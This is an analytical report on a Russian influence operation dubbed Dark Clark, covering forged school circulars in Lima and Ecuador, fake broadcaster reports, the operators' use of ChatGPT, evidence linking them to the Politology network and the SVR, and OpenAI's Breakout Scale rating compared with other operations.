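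Moreira (2026) also reported in *Ministra de Educación presenta denuncia en la Fiscalía por manipulación política* that the emails dated from mid-April and described a compulsory program called "Loyalty and Service: New Guardians of the Homeland." Alcívar filed a complaint with the public prosecutor. In El Telégrafo's *Alcívar denuncia una presunta campaña de manipulación política en escuelas* (2026), she called the affair an orchestrated act of political manipulation and a direct attack on the country's educational institutions. The newspaper attributes part of her statement to a different minister, Cynthia Gellibert, apparently by mistake.

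Alcívar did not accuse Russia, and Chanatasig Solórzano noted that investigators still had to verify the minister's version. It is also not entirely clear what the videos show. According to the caption under Moreira's article, the authorities consider the video false, but BlackSeaNews reports that some schools did carry out the instructions. Both could be true if the officials meant that the order behind the ceremony was false. The link between the oath and Dark Clark is weaker than in the Peruvian case because it comes from BlackSeaNews, which reports it at third hand.

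The similar methods do suggest that the same people were behind both sets of emails. In both countries, a Gmail account with an official-sounding name sent schools a compulsory order to display portraits linking the government in question to a controversial figure and to send back photographs. The Ecuadorian emails went out about a month before the date on the Peruvian circular. In both countries, the official denial came roughly two months after the emails.

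The Ecuadorian version targeted the country's own president. Children swearing loyalty to him and to a foreign security contractor make him look like an autocrat, and Ecuadorians could see this without reading about it in a foreign newspaper. That may be why the minister learned of it and answered so publicly. The Peruvian version was meant to damage Ukraine, so Peruvian officials had less reason to notice it until the embassy contacted them.

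### Where a phone call would have helped

The schools had the best chance to stop the Peruvian story. If they received the circular on or near its date, they had about nine days before the event. The forgers had claimed to be copying in the seven local education offices and had ordered them to supervise the activity. A principal could have called the local office to ask, for example, who would provide the portraits, and would have learned that the office knew nothing about the event. DRELM later found the forgery by looking up the file number, which an official could have done in May.

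A call to the embassy would have worked as well, because even without knowing about the forged circular, the embassy could have said that it had no event planned at any school in Lima.

The embassy was the obvious place for La Razón's reporter to call, because the paper was naming it in the headline. The school might well have confirmed the false story in good faith, since its staff presumably believed that the directorate and the embassy were behind the activity. Asking the school how the event had come about would have been more useful than asking it only to confirm the story, because a teacher could then have produced the circular with the Gmail address on it.

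There had also been a public warning in neighboring Ecuador, where Alcívar described the trick ten days before La Razón's article, including the false account and the request for photographs. A Peruvian education reporter who had followed the scandal there would have had good reason to ask who had really ordered a lesson on Bandera.

*Myśl Polska* could not have found the Lima warning on July 2, because DRELM had not yet issued it. The paper and the member of the European Parliament could still have asked a Ukrainian embassy, in Lima or in Warsaw. A denial might not have stopped them from publishing or commenting, since a writer who already distrusts Kyiv may also distrust its diplomats, but they would have had to tell their readers that Ukraine denied the story.

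After checking the document, DRELM signed a correction memo on Friday, July 17. UGEL 06 forwarded it to its schools the following Monday, telling them not to hold the activity, which had been due two months earlier.

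## Forged letters, audio and video, and how they were exposed

Besides the letters to schools, the operators worked on fakes for a wider public, including fake leaked documents and audio scripts requested from ChatGPT. Some of this material circulated online, and Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers and officials responded to at least some of the operation's false claims. But Antoniuk, NPR and Bot Mutiny do not identify any of the documents or recordings, and none of the three mentions a fake video by these operators.

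A few other fabrications are public in enough detail to list, including the two school orders, three stories the operators claimed credit for, and a false report under the name of the Ecuadorian broadcaster Teleamazonas. The fact-checker Lupa refuted the Teleamazonas report. Where the table lists the refutation as "unknown", somebody may still have refuted the story.

| Country | Medium | Supposed source | False claim | Where it circulated | Who refuted it | Link to the operators |
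|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Emailed circular | Lima's education directorate | Schools must hold an event honoring Zelensky, Petliura and Bandera | Schools in Lima; Peruvian and Polish media covered a resulting event | The directorate and the Ukrainian embassy | Credit claimed in their internal reports |
| Ecuador | Emails with posters | A directorate of the education ministry | Schools must stage an oath of loyalty to Noboa and Erik Prince | Schools in Quito and Guayaquil; videos of an oath on social media | The education minister | Reported at third hand |
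| Ecuador | Unknown | Teleamazonas | President Noboa is recruiting mercenaries for Ukraine | Unknown | Lupa | Unknown |
| Bolivia | Unknown | Unknown | Banks will limit cash withdrawals | Unknown | Unknown | Credit claimed in their internal reports |
| Brazil | Unknown | Unknown | A Brazilian influencer was sold to Ukraine | Unknown | Unknown | Credit claimed in their internal reports |
| Argentina | Unknown | Unknown | President Milei bought Cartier collars for his dogs | Unknown | Unknown | Credit claimed in their internal reports |

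The school orders are the best documented of these, because officials in both countries described them and a copy of the Lima order is public. Only the operators' own boasts, which OpenAI found unreliable, link them to the Bolivian, Brazilian and Argentine stories. Some of those stories may have started as documents or scripts drafted with ChatGPT, but the press coverage does not make that connection.

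### Forged and synthetic

Material is forged if it misrepresents its source, and synthetic if AI generated it. The Lima circular is a forgery whether or not a language model wrote its Spanish text, because the directorate never issued it. A fake leaked document that ChatGPT wrote is both forged and synthetic.

Synthetic material can also be published without a false source. OpenAI (2025) showed screenshots of an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia on a different Russian operation's TikTok account. An invented presenter doesn't impersonate a real journalist, but the people running the account can still hide their identity.

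The fact-checking site Ecuador Chequea has examined fakes that impersonate real people. In one, somebody used AI to alter a video so that Vice President María José Pinto appeared to say a sentence she had never said. Another, a video making a false accusation, used an AI-generated imitation of journalist Hernán Higuera's voice. Neither has any known connection to Dark Clark, but they show that this kind of fake was already circulating in Ecuador.

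The videos of Ecuadorian children reciting a loyalty oath may be authentic. If the ceremony took place, only the order to hold it was forged, and AI-detection software would correctly find nothing wrong with the footage.

Checking whether a document is forged is different from checking whether AI wrote it. Asking the supposed source or consulting its files is usually enough to expose a forgery. Lima's education directorate looked up a file number and did not need to know how the forgers had written the text. Even a perfect AI detector would have been little help, since a person can type a forged letter and an official can draft a genuine one with ChatGPT.

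### From a script to a voice

The operators could have voiced an audio script by reading it aloud themselves, hiring an actor, or using a speech generator with either a stock voice or an imitation of a particular person. The request to ChatGPT for a script might look the same in every case.

The operators may have used a speech generator, since they worked mostly in Russian and a generator can produce Spanish without a Russian accent. But they also knew how to hire Latin Americans without telling them whom they were working for, and they had recruited researchers for a fake research center, so they could presumably have found someone to read a page of Spanish. Without the recordings or records from a voice service, it isn't possible to tell which they did.

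The evidence is better in the case OpenAI described in 2025. In the most elaborate examples, the operators generated a video script in Russian, divided it into two-sentence snippets and asked ChatGPT to write a video prompt for each. They then had it translate the whole script into French. A video prompt tells an AI model what video to generate, so it would be of little use to someone planning to film an actor. But OpenAI wrote only that the prompts were "apparently" for use with other AI models, because it could not see the work done elsewhere.

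In that case, OpenAI also found a TikTok video praising Africa Corps, a Russian military force in Africa, and reported that the operators had used ChatGPT to generate its audio script. This establishes where the words came from, but the script alone would not show who or what spoke them.

The present evidence therefore does not support describing Dark Clark's recordings as AI-generated audio. That description could also mislead people judging a suspicious recording. If they expect a synthetic voice and hear a human one, they may conclude that the recording is authentic when an actor has read out a false confession or an invented phone call.

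### Noboa and the mercenaries

The false report credited to Teleamazonas claimed that President Daniel Noboa was recruiting mercenaries for Ukraine. NPR, Antoniuk, Bot Mutiny and BlackSeaNews do not mention it in their coverage of OpenAI's report, so it may be unrelated to Dark Clark. It would still have suited the operators, because it makes both Noboa and Ukraine look bad.

Earlier news had also made the claim easier to believe. In March 2025, during Ecuador's presidential campaign, *Luisa González rechaza plan de Noboa de contratar mercenarios* (Diaz, 2025) reported that González, Noboa's opponent, had condemned his plans to hire mercenaries to improve security. The article named Blackwater as the company he had in mind. Less than a month later, Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, urged Ecuadorians in a video to vote for Noboa. González called this an insult to the armed forces, according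 to Cuba's state news agency (Prensa Latina, *US mercenary questioned for campaigning in Ecuador*, 2025).

By the time of the vote on April 13, 2025, Ecuadorians had heard a good deal of argument about Noboa and mercenaries, which concerned bringing foreign contractors into Ecuador to deal with crime. The false report also linked Noboa to mercenaries, but in a war on another continent. The forged loyalty oath drew on the same association by placing Prince's picture beside Noboa's. This is only slight evidence that the same people produced both, since anyone who had followed the election could have had the idea.

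Teleamazonas did report on Ecuadorians recruited for the war, but its story points toward Russia. In *Familias de ecuatorianos reclutados para la guerra entre Rusia y Ucrania* (2026), published on November 19, relatives demanded to know where the recruits were and alleged that deceptive job offers had been made at the Russian embassy in Quito. The headline mentions Ecuadorians recruited for the war between Russia and Ukraine but omits which side they were recruited for, so someone who searched for the false report and read only this headline could easily take it as confirmation.

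### Did the broadcaster report it, and is it true?

Anyone checking the mercenary story has to establish whether Teleamazonas reported it and whether Noboa was recruiting mercenaries. The broadcaster can settle the first question by checking its own output. The second is harder, because a government can hardly prove that it has never secretly recruited anyone. Proving the report is a forgery removes the accusation's only evidence, but a determined believer can still say that Teleamazonas missed the story.

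Ecuador Chequea's headlines often separate the question of who published a claim from whether it is true. In one, the site said it was false that the broadcaster Ecuavisa had published a story saying Noboa was lying because power cuts were continuing, but left open whether the cuts had ended. The site has also confirmed attributions that readers might have doubted, including that Teleamazonas published material about a possible El Niño in 2026.

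CIMPLE Explorer, an online database of fact-checks, lists a claim that the news channel NTN24 reported Noboa had paid a million dollars to attend Donald Trump's inauguration. The fact-checking service EFE Verifica rated this "not credible" on January 28, 2025. The rating alone does not show whether the checkers rejected only the attribution to NTN24 or also investigated the payment.

Using a broadcaster's name without permission is easier than getting real newspapers to publish articles, as happened with the Peruvian school event, because the forger does not have to persuade an editor. But the broadcaster can expose the fake with a single statement, whereas *La Razón* could not have denied publishing its own story.

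### Bolivia, Brazil and Argentina

The Bolivian rumor that banks would limit cash withdrawals had the most obvious potential for harm. People who believe such a rumor have a reason to withdraw their money immediately, and if enough do, a bank may have to impose such a limit. Even skeptical customers may join the queue because they worry about what others will do. A forger therefore wouldn't need a very convincing document, and perhaps wouldn't need one at all.

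The rumor may also have started without the operators, since a broken cash machine or a cashier's misunderstood remark can set off rumors about a bank. If investigators had an early copy, such as a forged bank notice or a recorded voice message, they could compare it with the operators' accounts.

The Brazilian story should be easier to investigate because it concerns a particular person, whom a journalist could identify and contact, directly or through family. BlackSeaNews describes it only as a fabricated story about the sale of an influencer to Ukraine, and doesn't name the influencer or explain what "sale" means. The Brazilian story is also the only one of the three that mentions Ukraine, so it fits the campaign's main aim better than the Bolivian rumor or the one about Milei's dogs.

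### Fact-checks and authorship

A fact-check shows that a claim was circulating by a certain date and, if done well, that the claim was false. It may also preserve a copy of a post that its author later deletes. Fact-checkers seldom have the evidence needed to identify the author, such as account records or payment details. They can sometimes trace a story to the first public post, but whoever posted it may have received it from someone else.

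Style is not much help in attributing a fake either. The false Ecuavisa and NTN24 reports resemble the one credited to Teleamazonas, since each gives a real broadcaster as the source of a story that embarrasses Noboa. None of them has a known link to Dark Clark. So many similar fakes circulate that an investigator who attributed them to the operation by style alone would probably be wrong quite often.

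Fact-checks are also only a rough guide to how far a claim spread. Antoniuk reports that some of the operation's claims prompted fact-checks, which shows that they reached people outside the operation. But Ecuador Chequea has also refuted claims that Ecuador had activated a "nuclear arsenal" and that the American politician Kristi Noem was the country's new president. Checkers may choose a claim because it is spreading quickly, or because a reader asked about it and the answer was easy to find.

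Fact-checking sites also make it easy for operators to take credit for other people's work, because they list false stories and show that each one attracted attention. The operators could have picked a refuted story from one of these sites, added it to a report and cited the refutation as proof of success.

### What a denial is worth

An official denial is stronger evidence that a document is fake when it includes details other people can assess. Lima's education directorate, for example, pointed to a file number that belonged to an unrelated request and an email address outside its own domain. A denial without such details shows that someone in government thought the claim needed an answer, but the public must then trust an institution that would also have a motive to deny a genuine leak.

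This is probably part of the appeal of fake leaked documents. A supposed leak comes with a reason why no official has published it and nobody will confirm it. People who already distrust the government may even take a denial as a sign that the document is real. To persuade them, officials would have to point to an error that a genuine document could not contain, such as the signature of someone who had left office before its date.

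A denial can also spread the claim to people who had not heard it. This risk is greatest with a rumor like the Bolivian bank one, where a minister who goes on television to rule out withdrawal limits may give viewers the idea of emptying their accounts. Silence is also risky if the rumor is already widespread, so officials need to know how many people have heard it before they decide whether to respond.

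Headline wording can reduce the damage. Many of Ecuador Chequea's headlines begin with *Es falso que* ("It is false that"), so people who read only the headline see the verdict before the claim. If a headline says that the president denies recruiting mercenaries, those readers have to decide whether to believe the accusation or the denial.

In Lima, the education office that warned its schools attached the forged circular to the warning. Some principals may have first seen the order to display Bandera's portrait there, two months after the event, though with the directorate's explanation of what was wrong with it.

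## Leaked documents and the question of who ran the operation

OpenAI judged that Dark Clark's operators appeared to be in Russia and suggested a connection to Politology without asserting one. It did not attribute the operation to any Russian government body or intelligence agency, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

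Radio Svoboda, the Russian-language service of the broadcaster RFE/RL, went well beyond what OpenAI's findings establish when it introduced Дубровский's *"Темная Кларк" Кремля* ("The Kremlin's 'Dark Clark'"). It stated as fact that Russian special services had invented a spy and turned ChatGPT into a digital secretary.

### Russian operators and private clients

The Russian prompts and VPN connections do not prove that the operators were in Russia, but OpenAI presumably also had connection and payment records that it did not publish. It is unlikely that someone was framing Russia, because they would have had to keep up the pretence in private conversations with a chatbot on the chance that OpenAI would read them.

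Operators based in Russia may still work for a private business. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) described another influence operation that originated in Russia and "appeared consistent with an operation run by a marketing company." In its October report, OpenAI reached a similar view of the Iranian campaign, which, according to Bot Mutiny, looked like the work of a commercial actor for hire. Dark Clark's internal reports went to an unknown superior, who could have been an intelligence officer or a client, since contractors also have to report on the work they are paid to do.

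### Politology after Prigozhin

Politology was the political branch of the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary organization. Its consultants ran election campaigns, commissioned opinion polls and paid for press coverage, mostly in Africa. In January 2023 the United States sanctioned it, under the name Africa Politology, for acting on Prigozhin's behalf. Prigozhin led a mutiny that June and died in a plane explosion on August 23. The network survived him, and its employees call it "the Company," or La Compañía in Spanish.

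Much of what the public knows about the network's later work comes from a leak. An anonymous sender gave the editor of The Continent, a pan-African news outlet, 76 internal documents totalling 1,431 pages in Russian. The Continent shared them with Forbidden Stories and several other partners. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) describes them as strategic plans, staff biographies, accounts and campaign reports, mainly from 2024. The network spent nearly $7.3 million in ten months of that year and had 98 operatives by May.

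The partners authenticated the files through open-source research, comparison with earlier investigations and the expertise of European security sources. A follow-up article, *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026), reports that dozens of taxi trips in the files mention 8A Pirogova Lane in Saint Petersburg, where Sergei Klyukin, a senior member of the network, registered a company. The expenses also include an order for 245 carnations, placed exactly a year after Prigozhin's death. Hundreds of pages of dull expenses that agree with outside records would be much harder to forge than a sinister strategy paper.

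Authentic documents can still contain false claims. Peruchon and colleagues found that the documents' writers praised their own exploits, sometimes took credit for other organizations' achievements and left out their failures. The leak is therefore good evidence of who worked for the network and what it spent, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. The most recent file dates from November 6, 2024, eighteen months before the forged order to schools in Lima, so the leak cannot contain anything about that order.

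### Dog collars, graffiti and questions about Wagner

Lautman describes two reasons why OpenAI suggested that Dark Clark might be linked to Politology. The operators claimed credit for work that others had already linked to Politology, including the false story about Milei's Cartier dog collars and the graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. According to Johnson, they asked about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organization. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organization was behind both sets of activities.

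The operators' claims of credit would show that they belonged to Politology only if Politology produced the story and the graffiti and the operators were truthful about their own part. It is doubtful that they were, because they are known to have claimed other people's work. Politology's role may be doubtful too. If the earlier link to Politology came from the network's own boasts, two groups that tend to exaggerate may have claimed the same graffiti.

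On the other hand, stealing credit from a well-known Russian network is riskier than stealing it from anonymous protesters, since a superior with contacts in that world might recognize the work. This makes the claims a little more credible, provided the superior was in a position to know. But the operators may have picked these examples because someone had already described them as successful Russian operations.

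The questions to ChatGPT are also ambiguous. An employee of Politology might ask what the press had found about it, particularly after the leak became public in February 2026. A job applicant might ask the same thing, as might a competitor who wanted to learn from its methods. An employee would have less need to ask basic questions, such as who founded the organization. The exact wording of the prompts would help tell these possibilities apart, but Johnson and Lautman do not quote it.

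OpenAI had better evidence for its conclusion that the operators controlled the Social Research Center. Johnson reports that they discussed wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing, which suggested that they were managers rather than employees or observers. The press accounts of OpenAI's report mention no similar inside knowledge of Politology, such as its staff's salaries or plans it had not yet carried out. Such knowledge would be far more persuasive than the operators' curiosity about it.

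### Similar countries and methods

The leaked files add some circumstantial support. Africanews (2026) lists Argentina and Bolivia among the countries where Politology deployed teams in 2024 and 2025, and Dark Clark seemed to focus most on the domestic politics of those two countries. Their methods are also similar in some ways.

| | Politology, according to the leaked files | Dark Clark, according to OpenAI or the operators |
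|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Paid for articles; claimed a football banner against support for Kyiv | Claimed the dog-collar story and graffiti against Milei |
| Bolivia | Sent advisers to help President Luis Arce in July 2024 | Released a fake recording during protests against the government in May 2026 |
| Forged letters | Circulated a letter falsely attributed to Britain in Namibia | Said they had emailed Lima schools in the education authority's name |
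| Official denials | Cited a British denial as a sign of success | Drew denials from governments in Latin America |

The Namibian case is the closest match in method. Before the country's 2024 presidential election, the network circulated a forged letter accusing Britain of secretly financing the opposition. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) reports that the network's employees later boasted that 1.7 million people had seen the story on social media and that the British ambassador had to deny it on national television. Dark Clark's operators also forged letters and reported their successes to a superior. But forged letters have long been common in politics, and most organizations expect some kind of report.

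Graffiti is no more distinctive. Layan and colleagues found that the Company spent $3,400 in Angola on graffiti and a demonstration against a visit by President Joe Biden. Odessa Journal reported that members of a Russian network secretly commissioned graffiti in Buenos Aires, but it was against Ukraine, whereas the operators claimed credit for graffiti against Milei. The two may belong to one campaign, since Milei supports Ukraine, or they may be unrelated.

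In Bolivia the two operations had different aims. Politology sent seven specialists to La Paz to rescue President Arce, whom part of the public accused of staging a coup attempt against himself. They set up an "anti-crisis headquarters," worked on the government's public statements and planned smear campaigns against Arce's rival Evo Morales. The mission failed, and Arce has been in prison on corruption charges since December 2025. Forbidden Stories learned that the network had sent the seven specialists elsewhere.

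In May 2026 Dark Clark's operators did the opposite and tried to discredit a Bolivian government. Johnson describes a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. The change could still fit Politology, because a network that had lost its ally might well want to trouble his successor. But it means that Dark Clark can't be treated as a simple continuation of the office in La Paz.

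The recording is a better place to look for a link than the dog collars, because OpenAI ties it to the operators themselves. The same is true of another fake recording, in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. If Politology paid or controlled the first accounts to post these recordings, that would connect the two organizations without relying on the operators' boasts.

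### Two invoices from Madrid

Politology's use of ChatGPT is better documented. In July 2026 All Eyes on Wagner (2026), an investigative project run by the group INPACT, reported on two invoices for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The invoices, from April and May, were for a little over €20 each. The billing address was an apartment building on the Gran Vía in Madrid where tourists can rent rooms.

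The invoices included two email addresses. By comparing them with other online accounts, the investigators linked them to Artur Tevosyan, who coordinates Politology's influence work in the Central African Republic. One invoice carried the name David Denis. A man of that name had worked at the French embassy in Bangui, the country's capital, and media affiliated with Politology had begun a smear campaign against him in March. All Eyes on Wagner treats the name as a direct link to that campaign. The investigators also suggest it may only have been a joke, but few people outside Bangui would have thought of using that name.

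OpenAI used the information to find and suspend a group of ChatGPT accounts. A company representative said the users had mainly translated and summarized press reviews about the Central African Republic and done open-source research. Anthropic said it was investigating.

None of this ties the invoices to Dark Clark. The invoices concern a different continent, the investigators do not mention the Latin American operation, and Lautman notes that the investigators did not establish a connection. Both groups of accounts used a chatbot for translation and summaries, but these uses are so common that the overlap is very weak evidence of a link.

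The invoices also bear on the attribution. By July OpenAI could associate a set of accounts with a known Politology coordinator and compare their payment details, connections and prompts with those of the Dark Clark accounts. Three months later it still wrote only of possible links, which suggests that any comparison it made did not produce a clear match. That would be unsurprising even if both groups worked for Politology, since teams in Bangui and Saint Petersburg could easily have bought their subscriptions separately.

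### The SVR and the Company

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, is linked to the operation through Politology, and the leaked files mention the SVR repeatedly. A strategy document that probably dates from August 2023 calls for the SVR to place an agent of Russian influence in the leadership of the United Nations mission in the Central African Republic, and to supply information on French and American plans in the Sahel. These requests show a close relationship, but not that the SVR was in charge, since a private organization can also ask an intelligence service for favors.

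The claim of control depends more on European security sources, who told the journalists that the SVR had moved from supporting the network to supervising it directly by the end of 2023. On February 14, 2026, Peruchon and colleagues still said a financial link was difficult to establish, partly because the network handled much of its budget in cash.

Six days later Layan and colleagues reported evidence of such a link from a document outside the original leak, a set of questions and answers prepared for a meeting on December 15, 2023, between the SVR and Sergei Mashkevich, the head of Politology. Somebody affiliated with the SVR asked which bank the network would use and how it would make its spending look normal to Russian regulators. The network replied that it would need a contact from the service to help open the account. On December 20 two companies, Intertechtrade LLC and JSC Inter,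 signed a contract. According to the article, the SVR was to send money to Intertechtrade, which would pass it to Inter in amounts small enough to avoid attention. Russian databases contain so little about Intertechtrade's director that the reporters think he is probably fictitious.

The article also names two men as the SVR's link to the network. It says that Dmitry Faddeev, a general and former first deputy to the SVR's director, sets the network's main priorities, and that Ilya Savelyev, an SVR officer, keeps in regular contact with its managers.

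This is a fairly strong case that the SVR arranged to finance Politology in secret. The article describes the arrangement and the contract but no bank record of money leaving the SVR. The evidence for day-to-day command is weaker because it comes largely from unnamed sources. The partners have also described the relationship differently. All Eyes on Wagner (2026) wrote on February 14 that the SVR "directly controlled" the network, but another article by All Eyes on Wagner (2026), published on February 20, described the network as working "in concert with" the SVR.

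Even if the SVR completely controlled Politology, that would implicate the SVR in Dark Clark only if Politology ran the operation. Ruling out Politology would not clear the SVR, because it could have hired someone else.

The SVR did not answer questions from Forbidden Stories and its partners, and neither did any of the people they named. Antoniuk, Johnson and Bot Mutiny include no Russian response to OpenAI's findings. Argentine authorities named two Russians, Lev Andriashvili and Irina Yakovenko, as key members of the network behind the graffiti and football banners in Buenos Aires. Odessa Journal reports that the couple still live in the city and deny any ties to the intelligence services.

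### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most direct proof of Politology's involvement would be a person who appears in both OpenAI's records and the journalists' records. OpenAI has whatever email addresses and payment details the operators gave it, and the journalists have the names of more than 60 of the network's agents. Two email addresses were enough to identify Tevosyan. The Dark Clark operators may have been more careful, but one reused address or phone number could be enough to identify one of them.

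Payment records are another possible source of evidence. The Social Research Center paid salaries to people in Latin America, who may still have details of the transfers. An investigator could trace the sender and look for the same company or account in Politology's books. The leaked accounts end in 2024, before the known Dark Clark activity, but Forbidden Stories has since seen newer internal documents, so someone with access to the network's files was apparently still willing to share them. The newer documents show at least 52 people working at the Saint Petersburg headquarters in December 2025.

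Even if the operators' accounts contained an early draft of the dog-collar story, showing whom they wrote it for would take separate evidence, such as a payment or an instruction in Politology's files.

To prove that the state directed the operation, investigators would have to identify the superior who received the internal reports, or show that an agency assigned the work or paid for it. OpenAI has given its information to the authorities, who can demand bank and phone company records that journalists cannot obtain. If a government then names the SVR, outsiders will need to see at least some of those records to judge whether it is right.

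## How far the operation reached, compared with others

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an influence operation has spread beyond where it began. Ben Nimmo proposed the scale in a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, before he joined OpenAI.

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) starts from the problem that outsiders can seldom tell whether an operation has changed anyone's mind. They would need opinion polls from before, during and after it, but they usually discover an operation when it is already under way. They also may not know what the operators wanted. In May 2016, for example, the Internet Research Agency secretly organized two opposing rallies in Houston, one against an Islamic cultural center and one against the protesters, and told the anti-Islamic side to feel free to bring guns. Nimmo at first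 thought the Russians had succeeded. He later became less sure, because fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, about 60 people turned out against them, and nobody was hurt. Whether the operation failed depends on what the Russians had hoped for.

Nimmo therefore measured how far a message spreads. A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and its movement between groups often leaves public traces. He calls the place where operators plant a message the *insertion point*, and its spread from there to a new audience a *breakout*.

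| Category | How far the message has spread | Example from Nimmo's paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 tweets in Poland in 2017 that died out within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | A pro-Chinese spam network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms, but not the mainstream media | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
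| 4 | The mainstream media | A false story about Qatar and the World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians who repeat it | Donald Trump's claim in 2016 that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or any operation that includes a call for violence | Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led senior officials to resign |

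An operation's rating applies to a particular moment and can change. The Internet Research Agency's work spread little in 2014, reached Category 6 in 2016 and had no breakout in November 2018.

### From a school's inbox to Category 5

Dark Clark's best-known story began with emails to school principals in Lima. The principals count as an insertion point under Nimmo's definition, which includes individuals whom the operators contact by email. The first three categories concern social media platforms, so they have little bearing on this story.

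The story reached Category 4 when the Peruvian press covered a school event. The Polish articles took it to another continent and language, but it stayed in Category 4 because the scale has no extra step for a second country. It reached Category 5 when a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. Nimmo includes politicians among "celebrities", and he counts hostile comment as a breakout if it introduces the message to new people.

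Without that response, OpenAI would presumably have put the school story in Category 4, like the Iranian articles it described in the same report, and Dark Clark would not have been the first operation it placed in Category 5.

A single response is weak evidence for such a distinction, particularly when the politicians involved can differ so much in importance. Nimmo's example for Category 5 is a US presidential candidate speaking at a campaign event. The same category covers the Polish politician, who is one of 720 members of the European Parliament.

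The far-right politician may also have wanted to keep admirers of Bandera out of Poland long before hearing the story about a school in Lima, and simply used it to repeat that opinion. Nimmo's scale can't distinguish this from a real change of mind, and he did not design it to. He wrote that a breakout "does not necessarily equate to actual impact," and gave the example of a policymaker who repeats an operation's message in a debate and has it rejected.

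NPR reported that this was apparently the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had come across, because a political figure had responded publicly. That is a fair description of a Category 5 rating, but the rating does not necessarily mean that more people saw this story than any other. The press coverage of OpenAI's report gives no readership figures for the Peruvian or Polish articles. Some operations with lower ratings had large audiences that OpenAI could count, including one whose most popular tweet had more than 150,000 views.

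The rating is also a poor measure of the rest of Dark Clark. OpenAI rated the Iranian operation's articles and social media comments separately. If it had done the same here, it might have rated the Social Research Center much lower than the school story, because nothing in the coverage suggests that a newspaper or politician picked up the center's 60-odd articles.

### A call for a ban and Category 6

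The operation would have reached Category 6 if Poland had adopted the entry ban that the politician suggested, and had done so because of the school story. But the politician only suggested the ban and, as a member of the European Parliament, could not impose it alone. Even if a ban had followed, it would have been hard to show that the school story caused it, because the dispute over Bandera was already so angry.

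The events in Peru and Ecuador make a stronger case for Category 6, whose definition includes "some other form of concrete action." At least one school in Lima apparently held a lesson because of a forged order, and the education authorities in Lima sent out a correction. Ecuador's education minister filed a criminal complaint over the loyalty oath, which may also have been the operators' work. Read literally, the definition could cover any of these actions.

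OpenAI's lower rating is still reasonable. The school event was the operators' raw material for a news story, so it is closer to the insertion point than to a result. The correction and the complaint were attempts to stop the deception. The Houston rallies are the nearest precedent, because the Russians also got unsuspecting people to hold an event, but Nimmo put them in Category 6 largely because of the guns. Anyone who had discovered the plan beforehand would have had to treat two hostile and possibly armed crowds as an emergency, unlike a ten-minute lesson with portraits.

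### The case for using the scale

The usual alternative, counting views, can give worse results. According to press reports, up to 126 million Americans might have come across the Internet Research Agency's posts on Facebook between 2015 and 2017. That number showed that the operation was big, but not whether it had any effect. Nimmo pointed out that it left out every other platform and could not show how often each person had seen the material.

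Operators' own accounts of their success are also unreliable, as the false claims in Dark Clark's internal reports show. The Breakout Scale avoids much of this problem because a researcher can find the Polish article, check its date and look up the politician's remark without using the internal reports.

The operators' claims still matter because they are the only known link between the forged order and Dark Clark. If somebody else forged it, the school story would still be Category 5, but it would not count toward Dark Clark's rating, which would then depend on the operation's other fakes. Some of those drew fact-checks and official denials, and they might justify Category 4 if the mainstream press covered them. Category 5 could also be argued, since a minister who publicly denies a rumor also repeats it, but by that standard almost any fake that a minister denied would qualify.

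In October 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with websites in Britain. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 in October 2025. The rating was easier to correct than a vague judgement that Stop News was "influential" would have been, because it depended on a specific claim that other people could check.

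OpenAI's use of the scale is awkward because the company finds the operations, holds the private evidence about them and rates them on a scale invented by one of its own investigators, Nimmo. *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), an OpenAI event page, lists him as principal investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team. OpenAI also benefits if the operations it disrupts look important. Nimmo warned in 2020 about researchers who choose comparisons that make "their" operation look bigger than it was. But OpenAI's record does not suggest that it habitually inflates ratings. It marked Stop News down and has given several other operations a 2 or a low 3. It publishes such reports under the company's name, so it is not clear whether Nimmo rated Dark Clark himself.

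### Dark Clark and four other operations

| Operation and date of report | Method | Use of ChatGPT | Placement in outlets | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia), October 2026 | False official emails, forgeries and a research center with real staff | Mainly internal reports; some fakes | Peruvian and Polish press | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran), October 2026 | Articles by seven invented journalists, and batches of social media comments | Polishing articles, writing pitches and comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
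| International Burke Institute (Russia), August 2026 | A supposed think tank with copied research | Social media posts, replies and logos | None reported | Low 3 |
| Fish Food (probably Russia), February 2026 | Posts for Rybar and for accounts with no declared link to it | Writing posts and editing plans for Africa | None found | High 3 |
| Stop News (Russia), October 2025 | False news sites and short videos | Articles, posts and video scripts | "Partnerships" that were probably fictional | 2, lowered from 3 |

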